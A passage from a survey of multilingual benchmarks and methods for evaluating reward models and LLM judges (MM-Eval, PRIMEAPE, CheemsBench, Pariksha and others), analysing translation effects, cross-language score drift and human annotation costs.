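But the studies don't show that English and Korean speakers prefer the same answers. The preference labels in Hong and colleagues' test came from English, so the test measures whether a reward model can recognise English preferences after translation. If Koreans preferred a different answer to some question, the English-trained model would get credit for disagreeing with them. The Korean training data was a weak alternative because it was machine-translated from the English data. Nobody in the study collected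 preferences from Korean speakers, so we don't know whether native data would have worked better than English data.

Chinese chat is a reason to suspect that it might, because even translated training data was enough to beat both English-trained models there.

### MM-JudgeBench: translation with images

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to questions about images. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, appeared in April 2026 and has more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages, or roughly 2,400 different pairs per language. They took most of the languages from M-RewardBench and added Bengali and Kazakh. Kazakh is the only low-resource language in the set. About half the items are general questions about pictures, and the rest are about charts.

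Gemini 3 Pro produced the translations, with each request covering all 24 target languages. Automatic checks flagged weak translations for a person to inspect. In the main human check, a program translated the text back into English and a reviewer compared it with the original, finding serious errors in 0.5% of about 200 examples. But back-translation is a poor test of natural wording, because clumsy Kazakh can become good English. A native Bengali speaker read 300 examples directly and found no bad ones, though 27% had minor problems.

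Of the 22 judges tested on the general questions, GPT-5 did best, averaging 81.3% with hardly any variation between languages. In Kazakh, the weakest language for most judges, it scored 80.6%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8% but scored only 62.0% in Kazakh.

Judges' accuracy also depended more on the order of the answers when the text wasn't in English. Laskar and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when they swapped the two answers. For the InternVL-3.5 family, the average change was 16 points in English and 31 in other languages. For Gemma 3, it roughly doubled, from 5 to 10. Averaging over both orders hides this effect, so anyone who uses such a judge should run every pair both ways.

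Translation quality had a larger effect than it did in M-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and 58.1% when two weaker versions of Gemini did the translation. The drop with the worst translator was larger than the gap between Kazakh and the average language. The Qwen models kept the same ranking with all three translators, which suggests that translated tests are more reliable for comparing judges than for measuring how good a judge is in a given language.

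The chart questions provide weaker evidence. They had no human marks, so Laskar and colleagues used GPT-5's choices as the correct answers. At least two of three human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of a sample of 300. Even so, a high score on this half mainly means that a model judges charts the way GPT-5 does.

### Do judges prefer translated text?

Machine-translated text often has a recognisable style called translationese, with stiff phrasing, odd word choices and sentence patterns borrowed from the source language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer translationese to text that people wrote or carefully translated.

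They paired each human text with a machine version made by translating it into another language and back. The two versions had to be within 5% of each other in length, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The measure of bias counts only pairs where the judge made the same choice both times:

bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

A judge that chose at random would score 50%. In the harder version of the test, the machine text also contained a small error. In one Chinese example about cooking oil, the human answer recommends moderation to avoid eating too much fat, while the altered answer recommends it in order to eat more fat.

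On open-ended questions with such errors, an untuned judge consistently chose the machine version 9% of the time in high-resource languages and 27% in low-resource ones. The rate was under 5% in English and 47% in Yoruba. On reading-comprehension material, the gap was much smaller, with rates of 8% in high-resource languages and 13% in low-resource ones.

These figures don't quite support the claim that judges systematically favour translationese. Even in Yoruba, the judge chose the human text slightly more often than the machine text. A judge that could barely read Yoruba would score close to 50% even if it had no preference for translated wording, so at least part of the increase could come from failure to understand the text. But there is some evidence for a real preference. Judges tended to choose the machine version when its internal representation was closer to that of English text,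 and when it was easier to predict from an English translation. Both are correlations, but we wouldn't expect either from random guessing.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained a judge to separate these two traits from the content of an answer. On the open-ended questions, its bias in low-resource languages was 16% instead of 27%. It scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for an earlier judge with the same base model and training data.

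M-RewardBench can't detect a preference for translationese because both answers in every pair are translations, so a judge with a strong bias could get the same score as a judge with none. The bias would only show up when a judge has to choose between one chatbot's natural Yoruba and another's Yoruba that sounds like translated English.

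## MM-Eval and PRIMEAPE: writing tests in the target language

A translated test can't include a pun that works only in Spanish, or a choice between natural and stilted Yoruba. Testing for either requires writing items, or at least collecting answers, in the language itself. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) did this for parts of *MM-EVAL*, a judge benchmark in 18 languages. PRIMEAPE, from November 2026, collects new answers and human judgements in seven languages, while CheemsBench and REPA each cover one language.

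### What MM-Eval contains

MM-Eval has 4,981 pairs in five core subsets. A sixth, much simpler subset covers 122 languages.

| Subset | Pairs | Languages | Where the prompts come from | What makes an answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | School maths problems, human-translated from English | The result is wrong |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | Conversations that volunteers wrote | Volunteers ranked it lower |
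| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Word lists that language specialists compiled | It gets a rhyme, homophone or alphabetical order wrong |
| Language hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | English prompts, machine-translated and corrected by native speakers | It contains stray words from other languages |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | English prompts, machine-translated | It complies with a harmful request |
| Language consistency | 50 per language | 122 | Human-translated reading tests | Its parts don't belong together |

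Only the chat and linguistics subsets, 18% of the core pairs, start from material in the target language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe MM-Eval as prioritizing native-speaker data, but that description is too generous for the other three subsets. In every subset except safety, people or models wrote both answers directly in the target language rather than translating them.

Coverage is also uneven. No language appears in all five core subsets, and Telugu has only maths problems.

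### One item of each kind

In one linguistics item, the model has to list ten pairs of homophones, words that sound the same. The better English answer has pairs such as "break, brake". The worse one mixes real homophones with "ears, nose" and "king, throne", so a judge has to check every pair. Homophones no longer sound the same once translated, just as the rhymes for "moon" that M-RewardBench dropped no longer rhyme. A Spanish version needs its own pairs, such as "hola" (hello) and "ola" (wave).

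A language-hallucination item in Basque summarizes two reports on city parks and asks whether expanding the parks is worth the money. Both answers say yes, with careful planning, but the worse one has English phrases such as "mental health" and "public-private collaborations" in its Basque sentences. The authors used GPT-4o to insert these phrases and checked that the result was convincing. Mixing in English is a fault when the user writes only in Basque, but many people mix languages themselves, and a Bengali speaker who does so may not mind a few English words.

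The other core subsets are closer to ordinary English benchmarks. In a reasoning item, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The right answer for 45 hours is $460, and the wrong answer is $412 because it counts only one hour of overtime. In a chat item, the user asks whether the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence, will kill us all. One answer sets out both sides, and the other calls the risk low if developers are careful. Neither is plainly wrong, so the label only records which one volunteers ranked higher. In a safety item, the user hides a request for inappropriate content in a fantasy story. The better answer refuses and offers a harmless version.

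In the language-consistency subset, the user asks for a reading test, and anyone who can read the language would spot the difference between the good answer and the bad one. The good answer has a passage about early humans and a question about when a species first walked on two legs. The bad one has a passage about courier companies but asks about colonization, with "Football" as one of the answer choices.

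### How evaluators did

Son and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges and reward models from 2024 or earlier. They report an average accuracy of 68.9%, although the totals in their table average about 67%. Average accuracy was 76% on language hallucination, 74% on linguistics, 72% on reasoning, 70% on chat and only 42% on safety.

Eight of the 12 evaluators scored below 50% on safety, so they usually preferred the harmful answer. They seem to reward answers that do what the user asked, as some of M-RewardBench's annotators did. Language isn't the main reason for the low scores, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 7% on the English safety items.

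The safety subset also determines which model ranks first. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 74.6%. Without that subset, GPT-4 Turbo would lead by about 3 points and the Skywork model would drop to fifth.

Evaluators generally did worse in languages with less text online. In low-resource languages, average accuracy was 12.8 points lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4 points lower on safety. The linguistics figure comes from 75 items in Galician, the only low-resource language in that subset. On reasoning, evaluators did better in low-resource languages.

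Son and colleagues also checked whether MM-Eval scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used a small language model to write 32 solutions to each problem in a multilingual maths test, then had each of five reward models pick one. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in the results, while RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores explained almost none. The check covered only five reward models and maths problems, so it is weak evidence about chat.

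### Scores that drift towards the middle

The 122-language subset tests whether an evaluator gives the same answer the same score in every language. Evaluators gave good answers lower scores and bad answers higher scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

One judge, Prometheus 2, gave the reading test about early humans 5 out of 5 in English and 1 out of 5 in Malayalam. Its explanation for the low score was that the question was about a device's battery life, which the test never mentions. In Amharic, it gave the courier test 5 out of 5, with feedback praising a passage about library services. The judge apparently made up the content of texts it couldn't read.

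Son and colleagues measure this drift with a Language Consistency Index (LCI). For each language, they take the average score of the good answers minus that of the bad ones, and then compute

LCI = average over languages of (gap in the language / largest gap in any language)

If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 1 points, the LCI is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3, or 0.67. Commercial judges scored about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6.

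The index is useful but misses some problems. If a judge scored every Malayalam answer one point too low, the gap between its scores for good and bad answers would stay the same, so its LCI wouldn't change. A judge that could barely tell good from bad in any language could also get a perfect score of 1.

### PRIMEAPE: five questions about every pair

MM-Eval uses one label to cover everything that makes an answer better. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they chose answer A, answer B or a tie and explained why in two or three sentences.

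In one English example, the user asks for Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A correctly names *House Party 3*. Answer B first names *Friday*, then contradicts itself by naming *Panther*. The annotator marked relevance, naturalness and safety as ties but preferred A on truthfulness and overall quality. In about 10% of all pairs, annotators preferred A on one criterion and B on another.

PRIMEAPE has 2,205 pairs, more than half of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Mikhailov and colleagues chose 125 English prompts, and authors and annotators translated 20 of them by hand into the other six languages. Five models then answered each prompt in the prompt's language, which gives ten pairs per prompt. Unlike M-RewardBench, PRIMEAPE can therefore include a choice between a natural and a stilted response in Yoruba.

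Fifteen annotators with native or near-native command of the languages labeled the pairs. They took about 12 minutes per pair at $25 an hour, so the first round cost roughly $11,000.

Because one person labelled each pair and a second reviewed that label, we don't know how often two people would have agreed independently, or how much of a judge's error comes from one annotator's taste. All 11 annotators who answered a survey counted English among their native languages, so they may not judge French or Hindi as people who speak only that language would.

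The tie rates suggest that annotators' habits matter a lot.

| Language | Pairs | Ties on naturalness | Ties on overall quality | Judges' average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 46.5% | 13.8% | 32.2 |
| French | 103 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 35.6 |
| Hindi | 200 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 52.0 |
| Norwegian | 174 | 24.7% | 10.9% | 35.1 |
| Spanish | 86 | 12.8% | 5.8% | 37.4 |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.0% | 33.5% | 44.3 |
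| Yoruba | 200 | 15.5% | 16.5% | 31.4 |

The annotators probably used the tie option differently across languages, since it is hard to believe that models write equally natural French 95% of the time but equally natural Hindi only 2.5% of the time. They also rejected more than half of the Spanish pairs as unsuitable, but none of the Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba ones.

### How judges did on PRIMEAPE

Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among them and might do better.

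Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, matching the human label 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would have scored 66.0%, because many labels are ties. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore rely mainly on macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies each of the three labels and weights them equally. On this measure Gemini scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for always giving the most common label.

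All of the five best judges did worst on naturalness, which M-RewardBench can barely test, with scores between 37 and 40.

The five best judges agreed with each other more (κ = 0.46) than with the annotators (κ = 0.28). In 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed, most often because the annotator saw a tie. Adding more judges of this kind therefore doesn't help much, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini alone. This could mean that the judges share a bias, or that the human labels are noisy because each comparison has only one.

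Judges' written reasons were a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right, because the reasons fitted the verdicts well even when the verdicts were wrong. People read a sample of these reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the answers. When the judge's verdict differed from the human label, readers could still tell from 87% of the reasons which verdict the judge had given.

### CheemsBench: building for Chinese alone

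A team that covers a single language can put all its effort into questions that speakers of that language ask. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark built from 1,146 prompts in existing datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. It includes idioms, couplets, classical poetry and questions from China's university entrance exam.

One prompt is to translate "The retainer said to him" into Classical Chinese. One possible answer uses "asked" instead of "said", and another uses "seated guest" instead of "retainer". A judge needs to know Classical Chinese to pick the best answer, and a benchmark translated from English would rarely test that knowledge.

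Each prompt has five answers from different models. Annotators compared them three at a time, in five overlapping groups, and a program combined the results into one ranking. When the comparisons formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the program treated all three as equally good. About a fifth of the human comparisons conflicted with the final rankings. When GPT-4o made the comparisons, between a quarter and a third conflicted.

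This procedure takes a lot of labour. Wen and colleagues had 29 annotators, who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. At that rate, a single pass through 2,492 prompts, with five comparisons per prompt, takes more than 300 person-days. Two people labelled each prompt independently, and several rounds of checks followed.

The best existing reward model on CheemsBench, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8% on the English RewardBench but about 75% on CheemsBench. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, answers and labelling, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of Chinese alone.

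In more informative experiments, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on different preference datasets and tested them on CheemsBench.

| Training data | Existing prompts | Real users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, translated into Chinese | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| HH-RLHF, English original | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback, among the best English datasets tested | 76.8% | 74.8% |
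| New Chinese preferences from human annotators | 85.2% | 82.3% |

As in Hong and colleagues' experiments, English data worked better than a translation of it. New human preferences in Chinese, which Hong and colleagues didn't test, worked better than both. Part of that advantage may come from the reward model learning the team's own conventions, since the training data and the benchmark followed the same labelling procedure. Still, a gain of about 8 points is a good reason to collect some native preferences before settling for an English-trained reward model.

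### REPA: locating the fault in Russian answers

*REPA* (2025), by Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, has 1,003 pairs of Russian answers. The prompts come from five public datasets, including Chatbot Arena conversations and Aya, a collection of human-written instructions. Others came from GPT-4 or machine translation, so even a test for one language may not be fully native.

Six models answered the prompts, and annotators compared the answers on ten types of error. A developer can use these labels to see what kind of mistake a Russian answer contains, not just that it lost. Annotators could also mark both answers as good or both as bad. Marking both as bad helps record shared weaknesses that don't appear in a ranking.

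### Harder items or a weaker evaluator?

The main drawback of writing separate items for each language is that scores can't be compared directly across languages. If a judge scores 80% in English and 70% in Hindi on different items, it may be worse at judging Hindi, or the Hindi items may be harder.

On MM-Eval's linguistics items, GPT-4 Turbo scored 92% in Galician and 79% in German, and GPT-4o scored 87% and 68%. German has far more text online than Galician, so both models probably know it at least as well. The German word lists probably produced harder items.

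The reasoning subset has a similar problem. GPT-4o scored 90% on the Telugu maths items and 78% on the English ones. Son and colleagues suggest that the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes in low-resource languages, which made its wrong answers easier to reject. The selection of questions may also have contributed to the gap. Each language started with 250 questions, and a question stayed in only if the model produced both a right and a wrong solution in 32 attempts. After this filter, 222 questions remained in Telugu and only 115 in English, probably because the model solved many of the easier English questions every time, which would leave mostly harder questions in the English test.

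PRIMEAPE's scores are also hard to compare across languages. Judges scored 52 on average in Hindi and only 32 in English, but this doesn't show that they understand Hindi better. They chose ties far less often than annotators did, which would lower their scores less in Hindi, where ties were rare.

### Using shared items as an anchor

A benchmark can reduce this problem by including an anchor set, a group of items that is the same in every language, alongside the native ones. In an invented example, a judge gets these scores:

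| Items | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native items, different in each language | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Anchor items, the same in both | 82% | 79% | −3 |

The anchor items suggest that the judge is about 3 points worse in Hindi. The other 7 points come from the native items, which may be harder or may test something specific to Hindi that this judge can't do. Results from other judges help to separate these explanations. If most judges lose a similar 7 points, the items are probably harder, but if the rest lose only 1 or 2, this judge probably has a weakness that the anchor items missed. It also helps to have several native speakers judge the same items, because a low score means less when the speakers disagree.

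PRIMEAPE's 20 translated prompts make its scores partly comparable across languages. When Mikhailov and colleagues recalculated the English scores using just the prompts that all seven languages share, the judges' average fell only slightly, from 32.2 to 31.8, so the extra English prompts don't explain the low English score. But the answers and annotators still differ between languages, and the English answers came from older models. Among the other six languages, average scores still ranged from 34 in Yoruba to 53 in Hindi on the 62 comparisons they had in common.

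A stricter anchor would also use the same answers in every language. MM-Eval's 122-language subset does this with human translations, but its items are so easy that they mainly test whether a judge can read the language. Harder shared answers would need careful human translation and could still cover only material that translates well. The anchor can therefore supplement the native items but not replace them, and anyone using both should report the scores separately.

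## Whether automatic judges' scores can be compared across languages

Most of the results so far show whether a judge can pick the better of two answers in one language, but developers often want a score that means the same in every language. They may want to know whether a chatbot's Hindi is as good as its English, or to block every answer that scores below 3 out of 5. For either purpose, the same answer has to get about the same score whatever language it is in.

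### Right order, wrong level

In an invented example, a judge scores three pairs of answers from 1 to 5, first in English and then in exact Hindi translations.

| Pair | Better answer, English | Worse answer, English | Better answer, Hindi | Worse answer, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The judge's pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages, but it scores every Hindi answer half a point too high. A filter that blocks answers scoring below 3 stops all three of the worse answers in English but only one in Hindi. The average score is 3.05 in English and 3.55 in Hindi, so the chatbot seems to write better Hindi than English even though the answers are the same.

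If q is an answer's quality and b is a fixed bonus for its language, the score is q + b. The bonus cancels when the judge compares two answers in the same language:

(q1 + b) − (q2 + b) = q1 − q2

Pairwise tests within a language, however many pairs they include, therefore can't detect a fixed bonus that the judge adds to every score in that language. The bonus doesn't change how chatbots rank on the same Hindi prompts, because they all receive it, but it does skew comparisons between languages and the results of applying one cut-off to all of them.

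### Higher scores outside English

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four LLM judges and four reward models for such a bonus. They used the parallel answers in RewardBench and M-RewardBench, which cover 23 languages including English, with about 100 answers per language in each of four categories. The LLM judges were given instructions in the language of each answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The reward models use different scales, so the team standardized their scores before comparing them.

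The LLM judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest average scores in Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and their lowest in English. Their scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text (Spearman's correlation −0.81). The translated instructions could explain part of the difference between languages for the LLM judges, but not for the reward models, which received no instructions.

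To see how this affects filtering, Zhou and colleagues set a cut-off that half of all answers would pass, then counted how many passed in each language. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 33 percentage points, and 43 points on harder chat prompts. One Skywork reward model passed 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, also had gaps of 14 to 33 points.

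These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer in each pair, because better answers tend to bunch at the top of the scale. The study therefore shows that judges score bad answers too highly in these languages, but the same may not be true of good answers. This pattern would fit Son and colleagues' finding that scores drift towards the middle in low-resource languages. A judge that misses the mistake in a Hindi answer will score it too highly, even if it doesn't favour Hindi in general.

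If that is the cause, pairwise accuracy should fall too, as it does for some evaluators. The same Skywork model picked the better chat answer 99% of the time in English and 74% in Hebrew, and another reward model fell from 97% to 56%. Measuring accuracy can therefore reveal part of the problem but, as the Ukrainian example shows, a small drop in accuracy can come with a very large change in what passes a filter.

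The 23 languages also include none that researchers usually call low-resource, so we can't tell from this study whether the bonus would be larger or take another form in Yoruba or Telugu.

### Does uncertainty explain it?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that automatic judges give higher scores when they are less certain. To test this, they measured how improbable each answer was under the language model on which each reward model was built, summed over the whole text. Languages with less predictable text did get higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 when they pooled the reward models and ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual ones.

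Two further tests suggest that uncertainty is not the full explanation. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, an answer's language still helped to predict its score after the team accounted for uncertainty. If uncertainty itself raised scores, less predictable answers should also score higher within a single language. They did in most of the safety and reasoning tests, but in chat they more often scored lower. Uncertainty may only be a sign that a model knows a language less well, which could affect its scores in several ways.

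### Subtracting the bonus

Subtracting each language's average bonus from its scores cut the average gap in pass rates from 33.4 points to 11.6. Some of the remaining gap could be chance, given the small samples, but scores were also more spread out in English than in Persian or Hindi, and subtracting a fixed amount from each language's scores doesn't change their spread.

The correction works only if the bonus is estimated from parallel answers. If a developer estimates it from a chatbot's ordinary Hindi and English replies, and the Hindi replies really are worse, subtracting the gap between the average scores would erase that difference in quality along with the judge's error.

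It also requires knowing which language an answer is in, which is hard when people mix languages. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixtures as English. With the English cut-off, 75% of such mixtures passed instead of the intended 50%. Code-mixing is common in India, so this problem would arise even if nobody were trying to get around the filter.

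### How often verdicts change with the language

A bonus that is the same for every answer would not change which answer a judge prefers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested whether judges keep the same preference when a whole comparison changes language. The test used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each pair in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English, under instructions to preserve every mistake. Four judges then evaluated each version with the answers in both orders. The accuracies below count a tie as half right.

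| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

The drop in accuracy understates how many verdicts changed, because verdicts that became right offset some of those that became wrong. With ties counted as wrong, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell by about 6 points in Chinese, since about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% went from wrong to right.

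Changing the language affected verdicts about as much as swapping the order of the answers, which altered 12% of English verdicts on average. The two problems also compound each other, since swapping the order altered 18% of verdicts in the mixed version. For Gemini, the figure rose from 10% in English to 22%.

Yin also showed the judges a correct answer in English next to its Chinese translation. They called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and chose Chinese more often than English in the rest, so they had no general preference for English. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a judge can recognize the two versions as the same answer when it sees them side by side, but not when it scores them separately.

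The main weakness is that a language model wrote the Chinese versions and no bilingual reader checked them all. If the model corrected a mistake in doing so, a changed verdict could be right. Leaving out 19 pairs with suspicious changes in length or numbers lowered the share of changed verdicts only slightly, from 10.7–14.4% to 9.1–13.8%, but this check would miss subtler corrections.

### Consistency across 25 languages

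Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, covered more languages with older judges. They gave five judges correct answers from five kinds of task, one at a time, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from 1 to 5. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. They describe the average as about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

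Some of these low kappa values overstate the disagreement between languages. Every answer was correct, so a good judge accepts almost all of them, and its verdicts in two languages would usually match by chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers to reading questions, a rate at which chance alone gives about 95% agreement. Its kappa was only 0.14, which corresponds to 96% agreement. GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.37 on the same task, but its verdicts in any two languages matched only about 91% of the time.

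Other judges really were inconsistent across languages. Llama 3.3 accepted 60% of the correct summaries, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 52% expected by chance at that acceptance rate. Consistency with English was generally highest in European languages and could be close to zero in Telugu.

Larger judges weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made them somewhat more consistent. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote of three open judges, but the vote was more consistent than the best of the three in only two of ten comparisons. It is mainly useful for avoiding the worst judge when you don't know which one that is.

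Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tried to use a judge's inconsistency across languages to improve its accuracy. Their judge translates an item into several languages, judges each version, and then decides again after reading its conflicting verdicts and reasons. On questions about how a short story ends, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.6% to 96.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 92.5% to 95.2%.

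The consistency figures in that study are harder to interpret. Fu and Lu report a kappa of 0.29 for GPT-4.1's original verdicts on the stories. But if the model is right 94.6% of the time, its verdicts in two languages must agree on at least 89% of items. Because half the proposed endings were correct, that gives a kappa of about 0.78 or more. The reported figure must measure something other than agreement on the same items, so the gain in accuracy is the more useful result.

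### Training judges for many languages

Another approach is to train a judge on examples from many languages. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write instructions in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, along with five answers to each, meant to earn scores from 1 to 5. This gave 10,000 scoring examples and 10,000 comparisons per language, which they combined with existing English data and 80,000 examples of scored translations.

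Pombal and colleagues call their new training data natively multilingual because a model wrote it directly in each language, but native speakers did not supply the scores. In a comparison across three languages, training on this data gave 64.8% on MM-Eval, and training on translated data gave 62.8%. The translated data did slightly better on M-RewardBench, which is a translated benchmark.

The other main attempt, *mR3*, trained a judge on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Its developers began with more than 3 million examples and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge them in three ways: with instructions and reasoning in English, with only the instructions in the target language, and with both in the target language. They kept the examples that GPT-OSS-120B got right all three times, and removed those that a smaller model consistently got right. The new judge then learned from GPT-OSS-120B's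 reasoning, starting with the easiest examples.

The next table gives the accuracies that *mR3* lists for 14-billion-parameter judges. IndoPref is a benchmark of preferences in Indonesian.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| M-Prometheus, based on Qwen2.5-14B | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| mR3, based on Qwen2.5-14B | 85.4% | 81.5% | 68.1% |
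| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| mR3, based on Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

Much of M-Prometheus's reported improvement may come from a low baseline. Pombal and colleagues measured 68.2% on MM-Eval for the untrained Qwen2.5-14B, so their judge seemed to gain 9 points. It gains nothing if the baseline is the 78.0% in the table. mR3's training greatly helped the older Qwen model on the first two benchmarks but added less than 2 points to Qwen3 on each of the three. Someone choosing a judge today would get most of the benefit by starting with a newer general model.

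mR3 was still most accurate with instructions and reasoning in English, even for answers in other languages. Training narrowed the gap, and native speakers rated its reasoning in their own languages well above that of the untrained model. But the filter that selected its training examples could also remove real differences in taste. If Hindi speakers preferred an answer that GPT-OSS-120B rejected, that example would count as a mistake by the larger model and drop out.

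Neither project tested whether equal answers get equal scores across languages. Zhou and colleagues did test M-Prometheus, whose average scores ranged from 2.50 in Italian to 3.18 in Hindi, the widest spread among their four LLM judges. Its two highest averages were in Hindi and Greek, which were both in its training data. Training a judge on a language evidently doesn't guarantee that its scores in that language will be comparable with its scores in others.

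### What an unchecked judge can be used for

Researchers often use automatic judges in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 had compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language. In some cases that language was English, where a check was least needed. Eight papers had no such check, including three that used judges on text in low-resource languages.

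A developer whose team has no speakers of a language can still rule out the worst judges. One simple test is to give the judge each prompt with two answers, its own and one to a different prompt. A judge that can't pick out the matching answer is useless in that language. Passing shows only that the judge can follow the topic, not that it can assess tone, naturalness or small factual errors.

A judge that passes can reasonably sort answers for human review, flag replies that don't answer the question, and look for large differences between two versions of a chatbot in the same language. It should judge every pair in both orders. Small differences need much more caution. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are random, a true win rate of 60% will look like 55%, and confirming the smaller lead takes about four times as many comparisons. If its mistakes favour one chatbot's style,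 the worse chatbot can win no matter how many comparisons the judge makes. Only votes from speakers of the language can show which kind of mistake the judge makes, and they can also help correct its results.

An unchecked judge shouldn't be used to decide a close ranking or to support a claim that a chatbot is as good in Hindi as in English. It is least suitable as the only safety filter, because in Zhou and colleagues' study the answers that received inflated scores were the ones a filter is supposed to stop.

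## Recruited raters: Pariksha in ten Indian languages and Community Alignment across countries

Checking an automatic judge in Odia requires Odia speakers, and enough of them may not visit a voting site, so researchers can recruit and pay raters instead. Researchers at Microsoft and Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work, did this in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Meta did it in five countries for its Community Alignment dataset. PRISM, the dataset by Kirk and colleagues, has participants from many more countries, but almost all of its text is in English.

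### How Pariksha collected its judgements

Native speakers at Microsoft and Karya wrote 20 prompts for each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. They wrote each language's set separately instead of translating one, but the health and finance prompts are similar across languages. One finance prompt, for example, is about the difference between a debit card and a credit card. An English benchmark would be unlikely to include the Kannada prompt about why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

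Pariksha evaluated 30 models, 20 of them built for Indian languages. It tested 12 to 15 models in each language except Hindi, where it tested 20. Answers could be at most 300 words because the raters would read them on smartphones.

Karya recruits workers from every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalized communities. All the raters were native speakers, and they went through training and a screening test first. They did two kinds of task:

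- In a comparison, the rater saw a prompt and two unnamed answers, chose the better one or a tie, and recorded a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds.
- In a direct rating, the rater saw one answer and could mark it as gibberish, which gave it the lowest score. Otherwise the rater scored its language from 0 to 2, how well it did the task from 0 to 2, and whether it was free of made-up content from 0 to 1, for a total of up to 5.

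Pariksha compared every pair of models on every prompt. In Tamil, which had 14 models, that meant 91 pairs on 20 prompts, or 1,820 comparisons. The team repeated 10% of them with the answers swapped, for a total of 2,002. Across all ten languages there were 21,690 comparisons and 8,640 direct scores. Three people judged each item, giving about 90,000 human judgements, and GPT-4 judged each item once, giving about 30,000 more.

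Raters earned 10 rupees for each item, which took about five minutes. That is roughly $1.40 an hour, which Watts and colleagues describe as several times the Indian minimum wage. At that rate, all the human judgements cost about $11,000. PRIMEAPE's first round of 2,205 pairs cost about the same.

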